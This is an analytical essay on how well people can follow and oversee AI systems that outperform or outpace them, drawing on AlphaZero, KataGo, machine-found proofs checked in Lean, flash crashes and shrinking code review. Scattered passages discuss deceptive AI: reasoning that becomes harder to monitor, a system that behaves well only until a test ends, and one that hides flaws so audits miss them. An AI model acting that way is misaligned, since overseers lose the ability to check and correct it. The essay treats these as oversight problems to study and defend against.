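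These results show that different people's formats have enough in common for a program to translate some of the meaning between them. That weakens Bostrom's argument about reading the brain, but none of these experiments wrote anything into one. The researchers also always had a known story or film to train on and to compare with the output. The language model supplied the fluent sentences, so some details in a sentence may not have come from the brain signal. And, as Jiang argues, a person may not want to send every thought that a machine can decode.

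### Complete data without an explanation

Better recordings would not necessarily produce a theory. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that people understand completely, the MOS 6502 microprocessor used in early home computers and games consoles. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors as it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor perfectly and repeat any experiment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

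The researchers disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Some transistors were essential for one game but not for the other two. Each of these does something much more basic that happens to matter in that game, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. Other standard analyses also found real patterns but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

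A brain may be easier to analyse than a chip in some ways, because it evolved rather than being designed by engineers. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that more data will automatically lead to a theory of thought. It provides less evidence about whether a connection needs such a theory. A child can play Donkey Kong without understanding the processor because the console has a socket for a joystick. The brain's nearest equivalents to that socket are its senses and muscles, and most implants today connect close to them.

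Neuroscientists are now collecting far more complete data on brains. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million connections. The team had also recorded the activity of around 75,000 of the neurons in this piece while the mouse watched videos. The map covers only about one five-hundredth of the mouse's brain.

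Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to videos. They pooled recordings from several mice, then adapted the model to new mice with much less data. The adapted model also predicted responses to kinds of images that were not in its training data. Neuroscientists can therefore predict a good deal of what the mouse visual cortex does without being able to explain it.

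Prediction alone may be enough for some kinds of writing to the brain. In 2019 Tolias's group used an earlier model to design images that would strongly excite particular neurons, and confirmed in living mice that they did. An engineer might similarly search for a pattern of electrical stimulation that produces a desired response. For a picture, the engineer can record the desired response by showing the person the picture. But nobody can record how a person's brain represents a belief before the person has it, so the engineer would have to predict that representation. Pooled data might make that possible, as they did for the gist of a story, but a theory of how brains store beliefs may be necessary.

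### Would the knowledge help AI builders first?

Yudkowsky and Soares raise another difficulty in a footnote. If scientists began to decode the brain's formats, AI researchers might take ideas from that partial understanding before biologists could finish decoding them. AI researchers would need less knowledge because they can try out a rough idea on a computer, whereas a device that writes to someone's brain has to match that brain closely enough not to harm it. Bostrom has a similar concern about whole brain emulation, since partial knowledge of the brain might let people build a brain-inspired AI before they could copy a particular person.

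This argument works only if an interface requires knowledge that AI builders lack and can use. If engineers can connect brains and machines with data alone, they will produce decoders fitted to particular people, which offer AI builders few principles to borrow. Even understanding the formats in which brains store information might not help AI builders much. To alter a woman's belief that whales are mammals, an engineer would have to know how her brain stores it, but a language model already stores that fact in its own way.

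AI builders would probably gain more from knowing how brains learn. Children hear fewer than about 100 million words by their early teens, while developers train large language models on trillions. A theory that explained the difference could make AI much cheaper to train. Research on brain interfaces might produce such a theory, because a device that wrote knowledge into memory would have to change the same connections between neurons that learning changes.

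The main reply is that AI now advances largely without brain science. Artificial neural networks did begin as simplified models of real neurons, and around 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based an image-recognition network on what physiologists had found in the visual cortex of cats. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of research on machine translation in 2017. Since then, developers have improved their systems mainly with more data, more computing power and better training methods.

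Neuroscientists now often borrow from AI instead. Zhang and colleagues' decoder is a transformer connected to an existing audio language model, and Tang's team used an early version of GPT. Pecchia reports that Byron Yu, one of the researchers behind the experiment on reversed sequences, said it validated principles from decades of work on neural network models.

Interface research probably does little to speed up AI at present, which is reassuring for anyone worried about its side effects. But an interface may still not arrive in time, because connecting machines to abstract thought may require a theory of the brain, which building AI does not. Yudkowsky and Soares's concern would become more serious if extra data and computing power stopped producing better AI, because developers would then have a much stronger reason to study how brains learn from so little data.

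## How much people understand of programs that outperform them

Programs already outperform people at some tasks, so we can judge whether a lesser mind can understand a greater one without comparing people with dogs. Chess and Go players have studied stronger programs for years, and mathematicians have begun to read proofs that machines found. In each case we can ask whether people can check, predict or explain what the program produces.

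### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A chess player who doubts a program's move can check it by trying to refute it against the program, but explaining the move is harder. Jeannot (2026) notes in *The Industrialization of Research* that even the strongest grandmasters can't always explain why a program prefers one move in a complex position, and that people trust the move because the program wins.

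AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its network had still learned to represent many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players don't use and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

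AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, 16,384 of them in the layer that the researchers relied on most. A search then compares possible continuations. The researchers took a line that AlphaZero chose and lines that it rejected, and looked for a pattern in the numbers that was stronger in the chosen line at every step. Suppose there were only three numbers:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
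| --- | --- | --- |
| After the first move | 4, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| After the second move | 5, 1, 3 | 3, 4, 3 |

Only the first number is higher in the chosen line both times, so the pattern gives that number a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. In general, the researchers looked for the list of weights v with the smallest total size such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers for the chosen and rejected lines, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Keeping the weights small leaves out irrelevant numbers. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way.

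The researchers discarded more than 98 per cent of the concepts they found. To get concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two versions of it, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version that didn't yet know it, which removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. A second filter kept only concepts that could be expressed better using the network's numbers for AlphaZero's own games than using its numbers for human games, and removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. This filter tests what appears in human games, which isn't quite the same as what people know, since a player may know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

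The study in Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tested four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

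| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's solutions | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because results like these have a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation and scores change by whole puzzles. The gain is still more than two and a half times that minimum, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but the estimate is much less precise than reported.

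A bigger weakness is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster studied random positions. Seeing a dozen surprising solutions may have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, regardless of the concept being taught. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already search for unobvious ideas. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

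The grandmasters' comments show how they understood AlphaZero's moves. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. After seeing this, the grandmaster was able to explain the bishop move, calling it clever because it provokes the pawn and adding that the pawn would give White's own pawns something to attack.

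Schut and colleagues describe one chess concept they found in AlphaZero, but warn that their words may miss some of its depth and admit that the link between its example positions isn't obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept still went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two. Similarly, people can often use a grammar rule of their own language correctly in a new sentence without being able to state it.

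Another concept involved valuing space over an extra pawn. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because Black could try to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suspect that human principles about material and king safety interfered. Some of AlphaZero's advantage may be impossible to teach, because it calculates more than a person can and so can handle more complicated positions. A grandmaster might therefore be right to play something safer even after fully understanding one of its plans.

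### Whether Go players understood or imitated

The chess study tested four people over a few dozen puzzles each. Go offers evidence from a whole profession. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to score 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and gave each move a quality score:

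quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would give a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gives 52 per cent, the score is 97.

The scores for Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other superhuman programs followed in 2017. The average move improved by about 0.6 percentage points. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so by move 60 that gain would add roughly 18 percentage points to their chance of beating a previously equal opponent who hadn't improved.

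Players also became better at departing from known sequences of moves. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game in their records. Before the programs arrived, these new moves scored about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, they scored about 0.1 points worse, and players made them earlier in the game.

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the players had just memorised the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. They also found improvement from move 20, by which point 99 per cent of games are new, up to move 50. Players' replies also improved when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would be no help.

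So the professionals learned something they could apply to new positions, but they may have learned good habits without learning the reasons for them. A player could discover from a program that an early invasion of the corner is usually a good move, use the idea in new positions, and still be unable to say why it works. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that observing a program's reasoning seems to improve players' decisions, which suggests that the best of them do more than copy. But a quality score doesn't show whether a player understands why a move is good. The score is also based on KataGo's evaluations, so players would raise their scores by picking up any mistaken preference that KataGo shares with the programs they train with. KataGo is so much stronger than any professional that this probably accounts for little of the rise.

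In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to style, the "tension" of a position. They treated the groups of stones and the disputed areas on the board as a network, and calculated how strongly the fate of each part depends on the others. When tension is high, one move can affect the safety of several distant groups. Tension in professional games has risen since 1980, bringing human play closer to that of the engines. General improvement doesn't explain the rise, because higher-ranked players' games have less tension than lower-ranked players' games.

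But the rise started around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early programs such as Crazy Stone appeared around then. Professionals were still much stronger than those programs and had little to learn from them, so part of the change probably had another cause.

In balanced positions, people's error rates rise through the late middle of the game as unresolved fights accumulate, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have therefore learned to reach the kind of position that engines play well, but not to play it as well as engines do.

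Some chess players seem to imitate the programs. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that as players accumulated more AI feedback, the openings they played as a group became less varied. This is a correlation, and the players who ask for the most feedback may differ from the rest in other ways.

### A machine's proof and nine readers

Mathematicians have explained at least one machine's result much more fully than chess or Go players have explained a program's style. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square have four such pairs. Tilting the square into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles gives five. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had found arrangements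 with more pairs than the conjecture allowed.

*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that nine mathematicians checked the argument and rewrote it for human readers in a paper published the same day. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would readily have backed the original paper for publication in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, if a person had written it. The nine had to discuss, simplify and improve the proof before other mathematicians could build on it. Another of the nine, Will Sawin, published a paper that month with an explicit lower bound for the problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the disproof has already inspired further work.

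Mathematicians could check and explain the result, though that doesn't let them predict what the model will prove next. This was easier because the proof used ideas people already had. Its central tools, called class field towers, belong to algebraic number theory, and Park says the machinery took about a century to build. The model's contribution was to apply it to a problem about points on a plane, where nobody had thought to use it.

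### What a proof checker guarantees

A program called Lean can do part of the checking. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean tests whether every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. Unlike a human reader, it can't miss a mistake late in a long proof because of fatigue. Its result also doesn't depend on whether a careful person or an untrustworthy machine wrote the proof, which makes it a practical example of a weak verifier checking a stronger prover.

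OpenAI used Lean when it released solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of the model Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript runs to 249 pages and that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that Lean's users put in place of a missing step. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. This omission doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are valid, but it makes it harder to predict how the model would do on another problem.

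Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a charity wants proof that a spending plan will never put it in debt. A programmer defines the balance as income minus spending, using Lean's natural numbers. Subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. However much the charity spends, Lean will accept a proof that the balance never falls below zero.

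A formal proof can also rest on assumptions. Park describes two attempts to put the Erdős disproof into Lean. In the first, an automated system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholder structures that passed the checker but proved nothing. The second team finished, but only by assuming the two deepest results the proof needed from class field theory. Mathematicians had proved these on paper, but nobody had written the proofs in Lean. Lean doesn't treat an assumption in a theorem's statement as a missing step, so a file can contain no "sorry" and still depend on something Lean has never checked.

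Someone therefore still has to read the statement, the definitions behind it and the list of assumptions. For a famous conjecture, this is usually far less work than reading the proof, and many mathematicians can do it. It takes more care when the theorem is new and uses definitions the machine wrote.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The company warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI had already said in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, experts can review only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. They would then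 know that the theorem is true, but they might not understand why.

### Whether explanations will follow

Park thinks understanding could disappear even as the number of theorems grows. Mathematicians learn to judge a proof through years of training under people who learned the same way, and Park fears that American universities will stop paying for this training if machines supply the results. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), however, suggests that people may learn from models faster now that models can justify their actions in English, which AlphaGo couldn't.

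The Erdős disproof gives each side some support. An explanation followed almost at once, but it took nine highly trained people to produce it. Both sides could accept that people are able to understand such proofs and still disagree about whether enough of them will have the training. (The number of results waiting for a reader makes this harder.)

They disagree more directly about machine-written explanations. Park warns that fluent English can make an invalid argument persuasive, and wants AI systems to put the claims behind important decisions into a form that a program can check. That would protect people from such arguments, but it wouldn't replace the explanation, because a formal proof can be even harder to learn from than the model's prose. A mathematician would do best with both, using the prose to find the idea and the program to check that it works.

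### Reading the model itself

A person can completely understand a model's proof and know nothing about how the model found it. Interpretability researchers try to explain models by studying the computations inside them.

They have come closest with very small networks. Park describes one that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, which works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The network could have memorised every answer, but it had found a method that turns numbers into angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150:

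270 + 150 = 420 = 360 + 60

A full turn changes nothing, and the remaining 60 degrees point to 2. A network has no dial to turn, but it can get the same result by multiplying and adding sines and cosines:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Anyone who knows this formula can predict the network's answers and explain why they are right. The researchers recognised the method because they already knew the mathematics. Park adds that the most advanced models are many orders of magnitude larger, that tools for studying them reveal only fragments, and that there is no general theory of how the parts fit together.

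People partly understand AlphaZero. Before looking for new concepts, Schut and colleagues tested their method on concepts that people had already named. The patterns they found held on new examples 99 per cent of the time for simple facts about which pieces were on the board, 92 per cent for a set of strategic themes, and 76 per cent for concepts that the chess engine Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. When the researchers altered the network's numbers slightly toward a strategic theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, which is good evidence that the patterns influence its play. But the method looks for one concept behind each plan, and many plans may combine several.

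Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor can check this text for mistakes or signs of bad intentions. The text is useful only if it stays readable and reflects what produces the answer. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the text readable. Rewarding text that looks harmless may improve the text without changing the behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

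OpenAI also released the model's account of its thinking on each problem with its August proofs. This account might help a mathematician see why a theorem is true even if it misdescribes how the model found the proof. But a supervisor deciding whether to trust the model needs an accurate description of how it found the proof.

### A system superior in every field

Chess, Go and mathematics are unusually good subjects for learning from a stronger program. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear goal, so anyone who doubts AlphaZero's advice can test it on a board. Mathematicians can check a program's proof against agreed standards, but advice on a tax reform can't be tested in either way.

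The experts also had time to learn. Go players can train every day with a program whose style stays the same until they choose to install another. If developers replaced a general system every few months, people might have only begun to understand its habits by the time it was gone.

A system superior in every field would also be hard to follow because it could combine several fields in one argument. Nine mathematicians were enough for a proof that joined geometry to number theory. A plan that relied on new chemistry, contract law and the behaviour of bond markets would require a team whose members trusted each other's reports, since none of them would understand the whole. Organisations already build aircraft this way, but the method fails if the plan's main risk lies in how its parts interact and nobody has studied more than one part.

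The system might also use ideas that no field has developed. The Erdős disproof was easier to understand because number theorists already knew its tools. If a system invented a comparable body of theory, people would have to learn it before they could follow the argument, which could take years, as the theory behind class field towers does for a good student. The chess study provides little evidence about this, because it tested only concepts that had passed a teachability filter, and its students were some of the best players alive.

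People may be able to learn more than these cases suggest, because AlphaZero was a poor teacher. It could show a grandmaster its preferred moves but could not answer a question, notice a misunderstanding or choose a simpler example. A system that was better than people at everything would also be better at teaching, and might find a quick way to teach an idea that nobody would otherwise have reached. But it would also be better at making a false explanation sound convincing.

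The grandmasters' test suggests a way to tell a true explanation from one that merely sounds good. After the system explains itself, people could choose situations it hasn't discussed and write down what they expect it to do before they see its answer. Only a true explanation should improve their predictions, as AlphaZero's solutions seem to have done. This works only for situations that people can think of and safely try. A system that recognised the test could also behave consistently with its explanation until the test was over.

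## How people fare when machines act faster than they can follow

A machine could think no better than a person and still leave people behind if it thought fast enough. Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is an emulated human brain on fast hardware. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the passage. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it would watch the cup fall for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter is nearer the mark.)

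Conversation with such a mind would be lopsided. A person who paused for five seconds before answering would keep it waiting for the equivalent of almost 14 hours. The person would notice only that every reply came at once and seemed thoroughly prepared. If they took a ten-minute coffee break, the emulation would have the equivalent of 69 days to carry on without them. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, points out that the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with one another.

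A person could follow any part of the emulation's thinking afterwards, but would soon run out of time. Eight hours of its work would equal 80,000 hours of a person's, or about 40 years in a full-time job.

### Reading and waiting

Suppose a system writes 100 words per second and a person reads 4:

100 / 4 = 25

The person needs 25 days of unbroken reading, or 75 days at eight hours a day, to get through the 8.64 million words the system produces in one day. Checking an argument or a program takes longer than reading it, so the gap is even wider. A faster connection to the brain would narrow the gap only if the person could also think about the words faster.

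People also slow a system down when it has to wait for them. Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much extra processors can speed up a job, gives the size of the effect. If people must do a share h of the original work at their own pace, and a machine does the rest s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If a project would take people 100 days, and a machine that is 100 times faster does 95 per cent of it, the machine's part takes 0.95 days and the people's part takes 5. The whole project then takes 5.95 days, which is about 17 times faster than before, but the machine is idle for 84 per cent of that time. Even an infinitely fast machine could not make the project more than 20 times faster, because the people's part would still take 5 days.

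| Share of the work left to people | Machine 100 times faster | Machine 1,000 times faster | No limit on the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 | 100 |

A manager who leaves 5 per cent of the work to people gains little speed by buying a machine ten times faster, but triples the speed by cutting the human share to 1 per cent. This creates steady pressure to remove people from the process, even if everyone thinks their part is important. Hiring more reviewers lets the organisation run more projects at once, but doesn't help any one reviewer decide faster.

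### Price changes that finish before anyone notices

For years, trading programs in financial markets have acted faster than people can follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation. They traced the start of the fall to a fund selling futures contracts through a program that set its pace as a percentage of recent trading volume and ignored the price. As fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, the volume rose, so the program sold faster.

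Much smaller and quicker events are common. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They report in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) that crashes became frequent at durations below 650 milliseconds, and spikes below 950. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that she is in trouble. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, Johnson's team found 18,520 such events, and many traders have stopped tracking them because they are so frequent.

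Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of events. This suggests a simpler explanation than that of Johnson and colleagues, who saw a market in which machines had begun to react mainly to other machines. If sellers are offering only 100 shares at $50 and the next offer is at $50.50, a person as well as a machine could push the price up by 1 per cent at once by ordering 500 shares at any price.

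Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, support this explanation. They counted price changes of more than 0.8 per cent, all in one direction, over more than ten trades and less than 1.5 seconds. In 100 heavily traded American shares they found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices tended to widen just beforehand, a sign that few offers were available. (The rise is less dramatic than it looks, since 444 of the 2021 events occurred in American Airlines shares on one day in January, when many traders who had bet against certain shares had to buy them back.)

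People can often explain these events afterwards, though nobody could have intervened as they happened. Larger disturbances are harder to explain. After prices of US government bonds swung sharply on 15 October 2014, officials examined data on individual participants and found no clear single cause, as *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* recounts. Even the order of events can be unclear. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) shows trades made one after another on separate exchanges reaching the market-wide feed at the same moment.

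When machines act quickly, people who stop to check information are also at a disadvantage. In Sandberg's example, oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War, which had taken place 40 years earlier. A trader who took a minute to read the tweet would have understood it, but by then the price had moved, and knowing the truth was no longer enough to decide what to do.

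### Code that fewer people read

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers until April 2026, when the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many requests as in early 2025. The paper's most cautious estimate attributes a rise of about 1.5 times to AI.

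The number of requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People reviewed more code than before, but the number of requests with no human review grew ninefold. For every 100 requests at the start, about 89 got a human review and 11 did not. By the end there were 310, of which roughly 211 got one and 99 did not.

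The share of requests on which a person commented also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent. A typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments per month, but the number of requests they approved without comment doubled.

The software did not get worse on the available measures. The proportion of requests that undid an earlier change, called reverts, stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that reverts miss many defects and are a poor guide to whether the code will be hard to maintain. A company that reads less of its code might also have fewer reverts because it notices fewer faults.

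Studies disagree about how long people spend on machine-written code. At this company, AI-written requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other requests by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' requests merged faster on average than people's, possibly because they were narrower. Lack of scrutiny may be another reason, since most requests that people wrote with AI in the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined closed without any explicit review.

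*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by 64 per cent for code change requests with signs of AI use and by 54 per cent for the rest. Reviewers may be paying less attention to everything, or AI tools may be removing the small mistakes that people used to comment on.

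Bodkin and colleagues report that the AI company Anthropic rated its model Claude as having "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, says the company is pushing towards a further stage in which hundreds to thousands of agents would run at once, most of them started by Claude, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception".

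A thousand agents writing 100 words per second would produce in one day what a person would need 68 years to read. Most of that text would be notes and failed attempts that nobody needs, but if a thousandth of it mattered, reading that part would still take 25 days. Bodkin and colleagues expect this volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts can't understand.

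### Stopping the machine at chosen points

People could make a fast system wait for them at a few important moments. During the 2010 crash, a futures exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds in the contract at the centre of the fall, and prices steadied when trading resumed. Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what was happening. The halt helped because it gave buyers time to come back, which shows that a pause can restore order even when nobody understands what went wrong.

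A fast system can give people time to think and still finish long before they would, if it pauses only a few times. For example, a system that does a year's work in a day and stops three times for a full day of human review finishes in four days, about 90 times faster than people. At each stop, the reviewers can study the work so far and the next step. They have to trust whatever they don't have time to examine, as well as the rule for when the system stops.

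Sandberg warns that market circuit breakers stop only the events that someone described in advance, and can create a false sense of security about everything else. A rule that halts trading after a large fall won't respond if shares that used to move independently begin to move together, which may be more dangerous. Acting late can also do harm. Someone who steers a boat by where it was pointing a few seconds ago will turn too far, then overcorrect.

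Competition makes voluntary pauses expensive. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more to traders. A company that paused alone might lose to one that didn't, so pauses are more likely to last if they bind every competitor.

### Checking a sample

Reviewers who can't read everything can read a random sample closely. Bodkin and colleagues propose checking people's understanding in the same way. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research and development and call the team responsible to a meeting at short notice. The team would have to explain the design, the code and the results without asking an AI for the answers. If they couldn't, they would have to stop the work and any release that depended on it until they could.

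If a proportion p of all projects would fail such an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, that chance drops to 58 per cent, and it takes 90 audits to bring it back to 99 per cent.

The formula does not depend on how much work the machines produce, so ninety audits are as informative about a million projects as about ten thousand. This makes sampling one of the few kinds of human review that can keep up as output grows. People still fully understand the projects they audit, and trust that the others are similar. The prospect of an audit may also encourage teams to understand projects that are never audited.

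Sampling is much worse at finding rare disasters. If one project in 10,000 contains a serious flaw, 90 random audits have less than a 1 per cent chance of including it. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore let auditors pick some projects based on warning signs, such as a large change that nobody commented on. That helps only when a bad project looks different from the outside, and a capable system hiding something would try to make the project look ordinary. No AI company has yet tried these audits.

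### Setting goals instead of approving steps

A car's airbag control unit decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. No driver could approve that decision in time, so engineers made it years earlier by specifying what counts as a crash. Organisations work this way too. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large shop. An employee can react immediately, but the company as a whole contributes only through its earlier decisions about procedures and where to put staff.

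Under this arrangement, people understand what they asked for and can see whether they got it. They trust the machine to choose the steps and themselves to have asked for the right thing. Engineers can justify trusting their own instructions for an airbag, because they can crash hundreds of cars and study what happens. The fund that sold futures in 2010 had less reason to trust its own, because its program followed them exactly and they left out the price.

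The software company met its target for merged code changes, but the count didn't show that people were reading less of the code. An analysis found that developers mostly hadn't reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces or working much longer hours. The typical change had grown from 35 to 61 lines, and more of the changes added features. Managers who want to preserve something, such as people reading the code, have to think to include it in the goal or measure it separately.

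Monitoring by exception has the same gap, because people look only when an alarm sounds, and someone had to decide beforehand what should set it off.

### Summaries, and who checks the summariser

A machine can also condense the work for people. If it cut the 8.64 million words one agent produces in a day to a thousandth of their length, a person could read the result in 36 minutes. With a thousand agents, reading each day's summaries would take 600 hours, so another machine would have to summarise the summaries. If it also cut them to a thousandth of their length, the person would read one word for every million the agents produced.

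A good summary lets people follow the general course of the work and ask about anything that looks wrong. But they have to trust that it includes everything they would have cared about, since that is hard to tell from the summary itself. Relying on an AI reviewer that reports "no problems found" requires even more trust, because the report gives them nothing to question.

Adding a second machine to check the first helps only if they make different mistakes. If each misses 10 per cent of serious problems and their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of those problems will get past both. If they are copies of one model, the second may miss everything the first missed, which would leave the figure at 10 per cent. Proof checking can settle some formal claims, and debate can settle some disputes that have a clear winner, but most of what goes into a report on a day's work is neither.

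People can test a summariser without reading everything it reads by hiding faults in the work and counting how many it reports. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a version of this in which an organisation directs an AI to sabotage its research and sees whether the usual oversight catches the sabotage. If a summariser reports 48 of 50 planted faults, people can reasonably expect it to miss about 4 per cent of faults like those. The result is much weaker evidence about kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

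They can also pick passages of the raw record at random and compare them with the summary. The chain of machine checks then rests at least partly on something a person has read, though this method misses rare omissions just as random audits miss rare flaws. Bodkin and colleagues think that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone proves the review adequate. The software company's steady revert rate is some evidence that AI review works tolerably on ordinary code written by systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone, but a mistaken summary would do the most harm when a system is trying to deceive.

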